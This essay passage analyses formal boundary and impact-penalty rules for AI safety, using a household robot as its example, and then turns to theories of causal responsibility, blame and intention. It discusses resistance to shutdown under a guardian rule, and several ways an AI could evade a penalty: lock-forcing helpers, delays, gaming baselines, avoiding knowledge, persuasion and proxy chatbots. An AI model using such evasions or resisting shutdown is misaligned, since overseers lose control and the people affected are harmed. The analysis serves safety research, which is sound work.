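Applying either definition requires finding the boundary first. Abram Demski (2023), in *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, objected that agents move, so no fixed set of places in a causal diagram separates them from their surroundings. When the occupant walks from the kitchen to the garden, for example, different air touches their skin. Demski later accepted that the objection doesn't rule out blankets defined by statistical independence instead of a fixed causal diagram. However, the sedative example seemed to call for more causal information. Davidad's simplified model may accommodate both causal information and moving agents, since its variables can describe a person wherever they are.

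People's boundaries also change over time. A reader of Critch's post asked at what age a child has a complete boundary, and how a dying person gradually loses one.

Since every real boundary leaks, *Unsupervised agent discovery* (2025) proposes accepting any blanket that leaks less than a small amount of mutual information, $\varepsilon$. Some leakage is also useful, because an agent sealed off from its environment couldn't learn or communicate. This tolerance is reasonable for locating agents in data but would be risky as a safety rule. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 bits, a robot that sedated the occupant at random on one turn in a hundred would stay within the limit.

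In the comments where davidad gave the seven verdicts, a commenter raised a more general objection. They suspected that any precise definition of a boundary would either leave easy ways to torture or destroy a person without piercing it, or prove unworkable. For example, if someone tried to be safe by drawing their boundary around the whole US state they live in, other people would have to cross it all the time, and those people's boundaries would overlap with it. Everyone would then have to work out which crossings people had implicitly agreed to, so the judgment would rest on that agreement rather than on the boundary. The commenter concluded that no reasonably precise definition can both be useful for analysis and come close to guaranteeing safety.

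One reply correctly pointed out that this is a claim about every possible definition and that the commenter hadn't proved it. But both definitions here fit the pattern. Infiltration is 0 for a sedative given with certainty, and davidad's definition allows someone to destroy all of a person's food. However, davidad doesn't claim that boundaries guarantee safety, and *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* presents them as a bare minimum. An incomplete rule can still be useful, as a law against assault is, if something else covers what it leaves out.

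It may be impossible to list everything the rule leaves out. Another commenter imagined that Bob, who wants to hurt Steve and remembers him well, creates minds that Steve would care about and makes them suffer. Steve never finds out. Nothing reaches his interior, so his infiltration is zero and the model of him predicts as well as before. Designers could forbid this act, but the commenter expected an AI that wanted to hurt Steve to think of others that no human designer had foreseen.

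## Whether a boundary rule can be evaded through others

Even with a definition of when something has crossed a person's boundary, designers must still decide which crossings the agent has to avoid. Critch's formula for infiltration does not settle this, because it treats everything outside the person as one environment. If a coin toss determines whether a neighbour across the road breathes in a sedative, the infiltration is 1 bit, whether the household robot, its helper or a burglar tossed the coin. Davidad's definition does refer to the agent, since an action pierces a boundary only if it makes the model's predictions worse than they would otherwise have been.

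Davidad has described the purpose of such a rule in two ways. *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* describes the goal as formalizing injunctions against doing harm and disrespecting autonomy, which restrict an AI's own conduct. But *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes a comment in which davidad's favourite target is to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings", and an AI with that target would act against anyone who threatened those boundaries.

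A boundary rule could take at least three forms:

- Under a guardian rule, the agent keeps the total number of crossings as low as it can, whoever causes them.
- Under a difference rule, the agent causes no crossing that would have been absent had it done nothing.
- Under a direct-action rule, the agent makes no crossing by its own direct action.

To apply these rules to the robot that wants the carpet cleaner, suppose the house is part of the occupant's boundary and a forced entry is one crossing. Critch's examples of boundaries include the fence around a family's yard. A reader of davidad's dialogue pointed out that property boundaries vary with law and custom, so designers would have to decide where they lie. The table shows how many crossings each rule counts against the robot. The entries are worked out here from the rules, since none of the proposals tests them on such cases.

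| Case | Guardian rule | Difference rule, one turn at a time | Difference rule with delayed effects | Direct-action rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The helper forces the lock | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A neighbour knowingly breaks in | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A deceived neighbour breaks in | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A burglar hears the weather report | 1 | 0 | The predicted rise in the risk | 0 |
| The occupant hands over the key | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

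### A guardian over everyone

The robot can't get around the guardian rule by delegating, because a forced door adds one to the total no matter who forces it. But a burglary on the other side of the city also adds one, even if the robot had nothing to do with it. If the robot could have prevented that burglary without causing another crossing, it has broken the rule.

Philosophers call this structure a "utilitarianism of rights", a phrase the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) traces to Robert Nozick. It treats the non-violation of rights as a good to maximize, so it recommends violating one right to prevent two similar violations. On this view, the robot should force one door if that stops burglars from forcing two others. The most familiar deontological theories are incompatible with this because they require each person to obey a norm, not to maximize how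 often everyone obeys it. In the comments on the compilation, a reader argued that killing Hitler in 1940 would have been right. The compilation's author wondered whether the theory needed something like "minimize net boundary violations", but disliked how close that came to utilitarianism.

Guarding everyone takes great power. Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) proposes an artificial superintelligence whose only job is to keep the peace between nations and prevent catastrophes. It would monitor the world closely enough to detect bioterrorism, and it would destroy an invading army's weapons and stop or audit the training of rival systems. It would also prevent people from shutting it down or changing its aims, except through a procedure agreed in advance. Neyman leaves ordinary murders to the police, so even this system would do much less than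 the guardian rule requires.

The guardian rule gives the robot a reason to resist being switched off. If it expects to prevent 40 burglaries next year, switching it off adds 40 crossings to the total. It also has a reason to build helpers, since twenty machines can guard more doors than one. And it can lower the total in ways nobody wants. A dead person's boundary can't be crossed again, so if the occupant is going to suffer three burglaries, killing the occupant reduces three crossings to one. Designers could give killing a much greater weight, but then they would be ranking harms rather than just counting crossings.

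### Only what the robot's own arm does

The direct-action rule doesn't require the robot to watch anyone, and the robot can always comply by standing still. The rule resembles what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls agent-centred deontology, in which each person's strictest duties concern their own agency. On some versions, someone who merely enables another person to cause an evil doesn't cause it. If a driver's family will die unless the driver takes terrorists to a place where they can kill a policeman, such a theory needn't categorically forbid the trip. It would still forbid the driver to kill the policeman.

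The driver still needs a good enough reason, but a robot that has only the direct-action rule can launch the lock-forcing machine or send either neighbour whenever that is convenient. Turner ran into the same problem with impact penalties in *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* (2018). Turner called an agent clingy if it stops other people from having effects as well as limiting its own. To fix this, Turner proposed a penalty that left out the effects of people's own decisions. The agent could then avoid the penalty by getting people to cause the effects for it, for example by threatening them. Turner knew of no way to distinguish forcing someone to break a vase at gunpoint from doing something after which they decide to break it, without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable.

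Designers could broaden the meaning of "direct" to include machines the robot operates by remote control. The robot would then program the machine beforehand and send it no orders. Naiff and Goel require the same of a helper that escapes a limit on power. The rule has even less effect on an AI that can only send text, since it could arrange any number of break-ins without touching a door itself.

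### Crossings that inaction would have avoided

The difference rule lies between these extremes, and whether it works depends on the baseline. If designers compare one turn at a time, the rule fails just as impact penalties do in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, because the robot is idle when either neighbour or the burglar breaks the lock.

Including delayed effects changes the result. Armstrong's posts concern impact penalties, and the following extension to boundary rules isn't his. Let $c_t$ be the number of crossings on turn $t$, and let $J(s)$ be the number still to come if the robot does nothing from state $s$ onwards. In a world without chance, the charge for turn $t$ is

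$$d_t = \bigl[c_t + J(s_{t+1})\bigr] - J(s_t).$$

The bracket counts the crossings that follow if the robot takes its chosen action and then idles. The last term counts those that follow if it idles immediately. Suppose again that the robot switches on its machine on turn 10 and the machine breaks the lock on turn 12. On turn 10, $J$ rises from 0 to 1, so the penalty is 1. On turn 11, the penalty is 0. On turn 12, the lock breaks, so $c_t$ is 1 and $J$ falls to 0, and the penalty is $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$.

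Over $T$ turns, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} d_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t + J(s_T) - J(s_0).$$

The right side is the number of crossings that have happened, plus those still on their way, minus those that would have happened if the robot had never acted. The robot therefore can't avoid the charge by dividing the construction into small steps. Ignoring negative charges can only raise the total. When chance is involved, the same result holds on average, so asking a neighbour who agrees one time in five adds a charge of 0.2. Attainable utility has no comparable guarantee.

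The early building steps incur no penalty, because a half-finished machine breaks nothing if the robot walks away from it. The rule penalizes whichever step makes the break-in happen without further work. Writing a delay into the helper's program doesn't avoid this, although it defeated the penalty on the agent's own goal. The delay worked there because the baseline included everything the robot could still do after a pause. In this baseline, the robot goes on doing nothing, so if it pauses before switching on the machine, the machine never runs.

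Armstrong's other trick also mostly fails against the difference rule. Attainable utility measures what the robot could achieve if it pursued some other goal, and the helper prepares a harmless response to that hypothetical. The difference rule depends on what will happen to the occupant's door. Under an inaction baseline, it compares the real future, in which the helper breaks in, with a world where the helper never existed, so the helper has no hypothetical to prepare for.

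This protection covers boundary crossings but not the power to make them. The robot incurs no penalty for a machine that can open 50 doors but opens none. An attainable utility penalty with an inaction baseline also fails to cover this power once a helper has neutralised the penalty.

### Where a helper still escapes

The sum above assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and the robot's action. A helper that reads the robot's program can break this assumption. In *(In)action rollouts*, Armstrong lets the helper know which policy the agent is following. Suppose the designers calculate $J$ by imagining a robot whose program instead tells it to idle forever. The helper could stay still when it reads that program and force the lock when it reads the real one, even though the robot idles in both cases. $J$ then remains 0, and comparing idling with idling gives 0 on the turn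 when the lock breaks.

Designers could prevent this by keeping the program unchanged in the projection and overriding only the robot's movements. They could also penalize the robot for the broken lock they find, whatever the projection predicted, but then they would also penalize it for any burglary the projection had missed. A signal from the robot to the helper is less of a problem, because the penalty covers the signal that leads to the break-in.

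Defining the boundary can also reintroduce a hypothetical. Davidad's verdict on the house enclosed in concrete depends on where people can normally walk. If designers check this by asking whether the occupant could leave on a typical day, the rule again measures an ability, this time the occupant's. A helper can then keep the door clear on typical days and block it only on the day the occupant sets out to complain about the robot.

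The length of the projection matters too. If it covers 20 turns, the robot incurs no penalty for a helper that waits 21 turns before breaking in. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at that point is still worth 0.11 to the robot. Discounting future crossings is safer than using a cut-off, because delay then reduces both the penalty and the reward.

The robot might also find a boundary crossing that will happen anyway. If a burglar will force the door at midnight, the robot's helper can force it at eleven and leave it open, so the number of forced entries stays the same. Some deontologists would accept this reasoning, since they distinguish causing an evil from accelerating one that is about to happen. Two robots in separate households can produce the same result if each sends a machine to force the same door. Either machine would have been enough, so neither robot could have kept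 the door shut by doing nothing.

Finally, the robot calculates $J$ with its own model of the world. Naiff and Goel warn that an agent under an impact penalty has an incentive to change its model until it believes its impact is low. They consider this incentive stronger than the one to tamper with a reward signal, because the changed model also helps the agent pursue its goals in the real world. For example, a robot that avoids learning what its machine does to locks would predict few crossings.

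### The cost of counting delayed effects

When the rule includes delayed effects, the weather report also counts against the robot. If a forecast of heavy rain raises the chance of a burglary from 1% to 3%, giving it counts as an impact of 0.02. A useful forecast can outweigh a penalty that small, but a strict prohibition would stop the robot from giving the forecast.

Naiff and Goel want a measure of impact to cover only predictable effects, since even lifting a finger can change the distant future. But people can know that an action will have victims without knowing who they will be. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, use this against moral theories that treat doing harm as worse than allowing it and as weightier than doing good. Driving to the supermarket slightly changes how long other people's journeys take, which can change when they conceive a child and therefore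 which child they have. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an action affecting the timing of 700,000 person-days has probably altered a conception. The people born as a result will cause some fatal car accidents that would not otherwise have happened and prevent others that would have.

MacAskill and Mogensen compare everyday action to rolling a pair of enchanted dice for a dollar, where a high total kills someone and a low total saves someone. Most people who think the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help would refuse to roll. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that, by the same reasoning, those people should do as little as possible with their lives. They consider this conclusion absurd, and therefore a problem for theories that include the stricter duty.

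The difference rule has the same problem if it counts crossings one by one. Eventually, the robot's errands lead to burglaries by people who would not have been born if it had stayed idle, and the rule forbids each of those burglaries. The robot can comply only by doing nothing. If it has already acted and must now limit the crossings counted against it, it would still have to act as a guardian and prevent burglaries all over the city, because almost none of them would have happened in exactly the same way if it had stayed idle.

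Counting totals avoids this. Let $N(a)$ be the expected number of crossings if the robot does $a$, and $N(\varnothing)$ the number if it does nothing. The unforeseeable crossings that an errand causes and prevents then cancel out, and the charge is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; N(a) - N(\varnothing)\bigr).$$

But the robot may now break into one house if it also prevents one burglary elsewhere. Without the maximum with 0, the robot would minimize $N(a) - N(\varnothing)$. Its actions don't affect $N(\varnothing)$, so this is the same as minimizing $N(a)$, which is the guardian rule.

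Turner feared that an agent penalized for other people's reactions would try to keep those people in stasis. Krakovna doubted this in the comments on *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, because stasis is itself a large effect. She thought the penalty might instead lead the agent to avoid undue influence over people. A boundary rule supports her view in simple cases. For example, locking the burglar in his flat counts as a full crossing by the robot and removes only a 3% risk of one.

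A designer could also stop holding the robot responsible for outcomes that involve another person's voluntary choice. That would excuse the weather report, but also the request to the first neighbour. MacAskill and Mogensen reject a similar way of avoiding their own argument's conclusion. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a narrower notion of causation tied to who deserves credit for an outcome.

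### Persuading the protected person

None of the three rules protects the occupant who hands over the key. The occupant heard the robot in the ordinary way, made a decision and opened the door, so this is not a crossing under either definition. Whether this is a problem depends on how the robot got the occupant to agree. It might have honestly offered to lend its owner's lawnmower in return, lied that the manufacturer had recalled the carpet cleaner, or asked forty times a day until the occupant gave in. Davidad's suggested criterion for deception would cover the lie, but repeated asking need not create any false belief.

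In the comments on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, davidad calls persuasion a weak point of the concept and asks for more proposals. Critch, quoted in the compilation, says an AI should respect a boundary around people's ability to decide whether to correct it, and should not diminish their autonomy by interfering with their perceptions or thoughts. This standard is broader, but it covers only one kind of decision. If designers extended it to decisions about keys, it might cover the forty requests a day. But they would then need to specify when a conversation diminishes someone's autonomy, which they can't do by counting bits of infiltration.

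The guardian rule could even encourage a robot to persuade people to let everyone into their homes. Entry isn't forced if the occupant has agreed to it, so a robot that is trying to reduce forced entries has a reason to seek that agreement.

Davidad's most drastic suggestion is to ban superhuman systems from communicating with people, with AI supervisors of roughly human ability enforcing the ban. This would stop four of the five cases: the robot persuading the occupant, the requests to the two neighbours, and the weather report.

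This would make the robot much less useful. It couldn't warn the occupant of a gas leak or answer a doctor's question. It also couldn't ask for the consent without which a boundary rule forbids the surgeon to operate. Nayebi's scheme, in which an agent waits for a person's approval, would stop working too if the agent couldn't describe the action needing approval. Davidad's wider plan reduces these losses by keeping superhuman abilities in a box, from which people extract only plans for limited tasks that verifiably meet safety criteria. People can then put questions to less capable systems, but they lose the advice of the most capable ones.

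The robot could also get around the ban by building a chatbot of ordinary ability to communicate for it. To stop this, the supervisors would have to recognise building a chatbot as a way of sending a message, which again raises the question of what counts as acting through another. They would also miss any signal that influences people but means nothing to a supervisor of human ability.

A guardian that policed persuasion would face the same difficulty. One reader of Neyman's proposal worried that a superintelligence controlled by the US or China might try to disrupt the other country's culture. The night watchman could prevent this, but the reader thought it was harder to tell legitimate influence from illegitimate influence than to tell peace from war, and that a slight mistake might lock in bad values for a long time.

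### Hurting someone without reaching them

The commenter Thomas Cederborg imagined Bob creating and tormenting minds that Steve cares about. All three rules permit this, even if Bob delegates nothing, because nothing crosses Steve's boundary. There is no crossing to add to the total, compare with inaction or attribute to Bob himself. The tormented minds might have boundaries of their own, but a rule that protects only Steve doesn't cover those boundaries.

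Cederborg argues that prohibiting this particular act won't protect Steve from a clever AI that already wants to hurt him. He compares such patches to confining an AI in a box after fixing every flaw that humans could find in the box.

The argument depends on the AI wanting Steve to suffer. The household robot only wants a clean carpet, so if the penalty for breaking in is too high, it can ask its owner to rent a machine. An AI that wants Steve to suffer has no harmless alternative, so whenever designers block one way of hurting him, it has a reason to look for another. Cederborg accepts that boundaries have this limit and says they might still help protect against other dangers.

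Cederborg mainly worries about an AI that takes its goal from a large group. Under one such proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Cederborg argues that under at least one version of the proposal, a small group of people who believe heretics deserve eternal torture could dominate the result. An AI that worked exactly as designed might then set out to hurt Steve. He proposes giving each person meaningful influence over whether an AI adopts preferences about that person.

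This would protect Steve when the AI acquires its goals, before it starts looking for ways around a rule. It would also have to cover any helper the AI builds, since a helper could acquire a hostile goal that its maker never had. It wouldn't protect the occupant from the household robot, which can break down a door without having a goal of harming anyone.

### Stronger defences

Designers can also help people protect themselves. Chris Lakin's *Protecting Agent Boundaries* (2024) starts with an example in which someone stabs a cat with a sword. For this to happen, there had to be a sword, it had to hit the cat, and the cat had to be unable to resist or dodge it. Rules for AI mostly address the first two conditions. Lakin also wants to strengthen potential victims, with faster vaccines, better encryption and personal AI assistants that filter out manipulative messages, negotiate and handle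 contracts.

A better lock works equally well against the robot, its helper, either neighbour and the burglar, so nobody has to decide which of them would have been responsible for the crossing. Before the occupant replies, an assistant could also explain why the robot wants the key. One contributor to the discussion of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* thought that people who find others distracting should usually become less distractible, though not when someone blows an airhorn in their ear. The contributor argued that if people could declare where their boundaries lay, they could exploit everyone who respected those declarations.

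Stronger defences can also make people more dangerous to one another. A commenter on Lakin's post worried that people have used nearly every defensive weapon to attack someone else's boundary. Lakin shared the worry but noted that encryption protects its user without providing a means of attack. He was less sure about physical technology, since the knowledge behind vaccines can also produce biological weapons. He thought physical defence has the advantage when enough of society cooperates. The commenter wasn't convinced, because even a very strong wall breaks under enough force.

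An assistant that filters messages adds another risk, because it controls much of what the occupant hears. If the robot can persuade or corrupt the assistant, it may not need to persuade the occupant.

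## Responsibility for what another agent chooses to do

A rule that restricts one agent needs an account of responsibility, because it has to count some of what other agents do against that agent and ignore the rest. Computer scientists have defined responsibility in causal models and in logics of action, and courts have developed their own rules over centuries. These approaches differ most when a second person freely decides to do the harm. Causal models treat that decision as one more link in the causal chain, but English criminal law normally treats it as breaking the chain, so lawyers need other doctrines to hold the first person liable.

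### Causes and degrees of responsibility

The simplest test of causation is whether the harm would have happened anyway. By this test, when two robots each send a machine to force the same door and either machine would have been enough, neither robot caused the harm.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use a more careful definition that Halpern had developed with Judea Pearl. It represents the world as variables, with equations that determine each variable's value from the values of others. An event is a cause of an outcome if both happened and the outcome depends on the event under some setting of other variables. If the second robot had stayed at home, the door would have depended on the first, so the first robot is a cause after all, and by the same reasoning so is the second.

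A further condition keeps the definition from counting too many things as causes. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. If Billy hadn't thrown, the bottle's breaking would have depended on Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. If Suzy hadn't thrown, the breaking would have depended on Billy's throw, but only because his rock would then have hit the bottle, which it never actually did. The definition requires the outcome to stay the same when such actual facts are restored. If Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock still doesn't hit the bottle, the bottle doesn't break, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

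A helper that forces a door at eleven, when a burglar would have forced it at midnight, is in Suzy's position, so its entry is a cause under the definition. These results depend on which variables the model contains. If the model includes who throws but not whose rock hits, Billy's throw is also a cause.

Causation is all or nothing, so Chockler and Halpern add a measure of degree. Let $k$ be the smallest number of other variables one has to change before the outcome depends on the event. The event's degree of responsibility is

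$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

or 0 if the event is not a cause. When a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters could have reversed the result alone, so $k$ is 0 and each has a degree of 1. When the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch sides before one more vote mattered, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. The two robots have a degree of 1/2 each. According to Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, the measure matches, at least qualitatively, the way people allocate responsibility.

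It would work badly as a multiplier on a penalty. If nine other robots were already sending machines to force a door, and any one machine would have been enough to open it, a tenth robot that joined in would receive only a tenth of the penalty.

The degrees of responsibility also don't have to add up to 1. Suppose the robot asks a neighbour to force the door, and the neighbour does so only because of the request. The door would have stayed shut if the robot had not asked or if the neighbour had refused. Both therefore have a degree of 1, and the neighbour's decision doesn't lower the robot's degree.

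*Responsibility allocation* can instead mean dividing a fixed total of responsibility among people. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) objects that the measure considers only the smallest group through which someone could have changed the outcome. Suppose a burglar alarm rings and nobody comes. The porter could have stopped the burglary with help from either of two residents, but the residents could have done nothing without the porter. The measure gives all three a degree of 1/2, even though the porter belongs to both pairs that could have acted and each resident belongs to only one. The paper uses the Shapley value, which considers every order in which the three might step forward and gives each person the fraction of orders in which their help makes the difference. The porter gets 2/3 and each resident gets 1/6.

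Deciding whether one event caused another is NP-complete even when every variable has only two possible values, so no known method is fast for every large model.

### What the agent believed

The degree of responsibility assumes that one knows all the facts. Chockler and Halpern define blame as the degree of responsibility that the agent should have expected, given its beliefs before it acted:

$$\text{blame} = \sum_i P(i)\, r_i,$$

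where $P(i)$ is the probability the agent gave to situation $i$ and $r_i$ is its degree of responsibility in that situation. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets and the others hold blanks, and none of the marksmen knows which is which. The one with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a blame of 1/10. Similarly, a robot that asks a neighbour to break in, expecting a one in five chance of agreement, has a blame of 0.2 whatever the neighbour decides.

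Blame depends on which beliefs one uses to assess it. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The blame is 0 given what the doctor actually believed. A lawyer might argue that the danger was well documented, and that the doctor should have known about it and measured the patient's blood pressure. The blame is high given what the doctor would then have believed. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have used both of these standards, as well as a third based on what the person believes after the event.

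An agent's own beliefs are the wrong standard for calculating its blame under a penalty. A marksman who is wrongly certain that he does not have the live bullets has a blame of 0 even if he fires the fatal shot. A robot could likewise reduce its blame by not finding out what its machine does to locks. Designers could instead use the beliefs the robot should have had, but then they must decide how much it should have found out.

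### What the agent intended

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternatives out of their definitions, which make President Truman partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. To judge whether his decision to use the atomic bombs was wrong, one would also have to consider what else he could have done and what would have followed.

Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner took up both subjects in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). To find out whether an agent intended an outcome, they imagine that the outcome will turn out just as it would have done after the agent's action, whatever the agent does. If some other action would then have been at least as good for the agent, it acted for the sake of that outcome. In symbols, the agent intended outcome $O$ by doing $a$ if

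$$U(a) \;\le\; \max_{a' \ne a}\, U(a' \mid O = O_a),$$

where $U$ is expected utility and $O_a$ is the outcome as it would have been after $a$. An agent can have several aims at once, so the full definition lets one fix a set of outcomes together, provided the set contains nothing unnecessary.

Suppose a clean carpet is worth 1 to the robot, talking to the neighbour is worth $-0.05$, and the neighbour has a one-in-five chance of agreeing to break in. Asking is then worth $0.2 - 0.05 = 0.15$. If the door would open just as often without the request, silence would be worth 0.2, which is more than 0.15, so the robot intended the door to open. Suppose the conversation also wakes the neighbour's baby. If the baby would wake anyway, silence would still be worth nothing because the door would stay shut, so the robot didn't intend to wake the baby.

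Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness separately from intention. They calculate how much the action raised the probability of the harm compared with an alternative, then reduce that amount if the alternative would have been burdensome. The robot can therefore be blameworthy for waking the baby without intending to.

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues adapted the definition of intention to AI systems in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). The definition depends on what an agent would do if an outcome were guaranteed, so they could infer the intentions of reinforcement learning agents and language models from their behaviour without taking a view on whether machines have minds.

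The concept of intention applies well to agents that act through helpers. A robot that builds a lock-forcing machine would have no reason to build it if the door were certain to open anyway. The robot therefore intends the broken lock, even if the machine leaves all its auxiliary values unchanged. But a behavioural test of intention again relies on a hypothetical, and the robot could prepare for it. If it asked every neighbour to open some door every morning, whether or not it needed the door open, guaranteeing that one door would open wouldn't change what it did. A tester who saw only its behaviour might then conclude that it didn't intend any particular door to open.

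### Effects that pass through other agents

Intention concerns the agent's reasons, not how much of an action's effect depends on other agents' responses. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, consider an AI that recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician who can override it. The AI recommends treatment C and the patient does badly, but would probably have recovered if the AI had recommended treatment E. This may not count against the AI, because E may be no better than C. The clinician might have disagreed with E and chosen something else that worked.

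To isolate the effect that passes through the clinician, they compare three worlds:

- In the first world, the AI recommends E and everyone responds as they naturally would.
- The second world is the actual one, in which the AI recommends C.
- In the third world, the AI recommends C and makes the same later recommendations as in the actual world, but the clinician takes the actions that they would have taken in the first world.

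The difference in the patient's chances between the third world and the second is the effect through the clinician.

A path-specific effect, which Farquhar and colleagues used to remove an agent's reason to influence people, compares only two worlds. It can give the wrong result when a clinician ignores an AI's advice and takes over whenever the patient's condition is critical. The AI's first treatment affects the clinician's next action by changing the patient's condition. The path-specific effect that Triantafyllou and colleagues examine blocks this route, so it is always zero for such a clinician. Including the route can make the effect positive even for a clinician who never overrides the AI.

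They tested the method on simulated cases where treatment had failed, selecting 9,197 alternative actions, by either the AI or the clinician, that would have had at least an 80% chance of success. Even when the simulated clinician trusted the AI a good deal, close to 40% of the selected AI actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. An investigator who looked only at the total effect would have blamed the AI's choice of treatment for results that depended largely on the clinician's response.

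The clinician in these tests was a program, and the researchers could rerun the simulation. With real patients, the third world never occurs, and data alone can't determine what would have happened in it. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore assume that chance affects each variable in a consistent order. In a separate test, assuming the wrong order could make the estimates much less accurate.

One also cannot always divide an effect neatly between people and circumstances. Suppose the robot opens a garden gate and asks a neighbour to force the door behind it. The neighbour wouldn't have tried without being asked, and succeeds with probability 0.9 if the gate is open and 0.5 if it is shut. If the robot had done nothing, the chance of a break-in would have been lower by 0.9. Changing only the neighbour's behaviour lowers it by 0.9, and changing only the gate lowers it by 0.4. These add up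 to 1.3, more than the total reduction of 0.9.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) avoids double counting by measuring the parts in order. It first measures the effect through the agents, then corrects for what the changed circumstances add once the agents have changed their behaviour. Here the neighbour stays at home, so shutting the gate adds nothing, and the whole 0.9 passes through the neighbour. Measuring the gate first would have assigned 0.4 to the gate and 0.5 to the neighbour.

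Designers can use these measures to find how much of an effect passes through another agent, but not to decide whether the first agent should be held responsible for that part. The figure is the same whether the other agent understood the request or believed a lie.

### Seeing to it that someone else acts

Philosophers also study agency with *stit* logic, named after the phrase "sees to it that". At each moment, several futures are open, and each agent's choice rules some of them out. An agent sees to it that something happens if it happens in every future that the agent's choice leaves open. A stricter, "deliberative" version also requires that it doesn't happen in at least one future that was open before the choice.

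The logic assumes that agents choose independently. If the robot can ask or keep quiet, and the neighbour can break in or stay at home, all four combinations must be possible. Broersen and Meyer (2014), in *Action, Failure and Free Will Choice in Stit Logic*, call this the theory's central axiom and suggest it can be read as expressing freedom of choice.

A striking result follows. If one agent sees to it that another agent sees to it that something happens, it was going to happen whatever anyone did. Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007), in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, even use this to define what is settled:

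$$\Box\varphi \;\leftrightarrow\; [a][b]\varphi,$$

where $\Box\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is settled, $[a]$ means "agent $a$ sees to it that", and $a$ and $b$ are different agents.

To prove this, suppose the robot's choice guarantees that the neighbour sees to it that the door opens. Take any open future, and let $n$ be the neighbour's choice in it. By independence, some future combines the robot's actual choice with $n$. In that future, the neighbour sees to it that the door opens, so the door opens in every future where the neighbour chooses $n$, including the one we started with. Since we started with an arbitrary open future, the door opens in all of them.

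In this argument, the robot and the neighbour choose at the same moment, but a request comes before the response. Lorini and Sartor (2014), in *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence*, prove a similar result for an agent who acts later. If the robot's choice today guaranteed that the neighbour would open the door tomorrow, there would be no possible future tomorrow in which the door stayed shut. The outcome would already be settled, so the neighbour couldn't deliberatively see to it that the door opened.

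Independence fails when the helper is programmed. If the machine's program makes it force the lock whenever the robot switches it on, the robot can't switch it on while the machine chooses to stay still. The proof no longer works because one of the four combinations is missing. The robot can therefore see to it that the machine sees to it that the lock breaks.

One can also describe this as two steps, in which the robot switches the machine on and the machine moves on the next turn. By then the machine has only one option and the broken lock is already settled, so the machine doesn't deliberatively see to anything, and only the robot did. Under both descriptions, the robot's choice guaranteed the result.

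The logic assumes from the start that agents choose independently, so it doesn't prove that one person can't control another. People do limit each other's options, for example by blocking a doorway that only one of them can fit through. Seeing to something is also a very demanding standard. If the lock-forcing machine fails one time in a hundred, the lock survives in at least one open future, so the robot hasn't seen to it that the lock breaks. A penalty that covered only what an agent sees to would miss most of what people would ordinarily say the agent did.

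Lorini and Sartor wanted to describe influence while still treating the influenced person as making a choice. In their example, two people choose in turn from an apple, a banana and a pear. The second person likes apples best, then bananas, then pears. If the first person eats the apple, the second can still take either remaining fruit, but will take the banana. Lorini and Sartor define influence as one agent ensuring that every rational choice another can then make involves doing a particular thing. "Rational" here means only that the choice fits the person's own preferences.

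This covers rewards, bribes and threats, which all work by changing which option a person prefers. A stronger version also requires that the person might have chosen differently otherwise. But both versions require that the choice be guaranteed, assuming the person chooses rationally. So a robot that doesn't know its neighbour's preferences and gets agreement one time in five doesn't influence the neighbour in this sense, even when the neighbour agrees.

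### When a free act breaks the chain

Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known defence of the idea that a free choice interrupts causation, in *Causation in the Law* (1959). In one of their examples, someone throws a lit cigarette into bracken and starts a small fire. As the flames are dying, a second person deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. The forest would not have burned down without both acts, but Hart and Honoré say that only the second person caused its destruction. On their account, a free, deliberate and informed act by someone who means to produce the harm normally breaks the causal chain between the harm and anyone who acted earlier.

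They gave a similar role to abnormal coincidences. Formal accounts now partly address these ideas. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a version of the causal definition that considers how normal or typical events are, because this affects what people call a cause. However, the definition in *Responsibility and Blame* has no special rule for free choices and would count the cigarette as a cause of the forest fire.

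In 1996, Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for Marco Bosque and handed it to him. Bosque injected himself and soon died. A jury convicted Kennedy of supplying the drug and of manslaughter, and the Court of Appeal upheld the manslaughter conviction. In 2007 the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, quashed that conviction in the English case R v Kennedy (No 2). The judges held that someone who supplies a drug is "never" guilty of manslaughter when a "fully-informed and responsible adult" freely takes it and dies.

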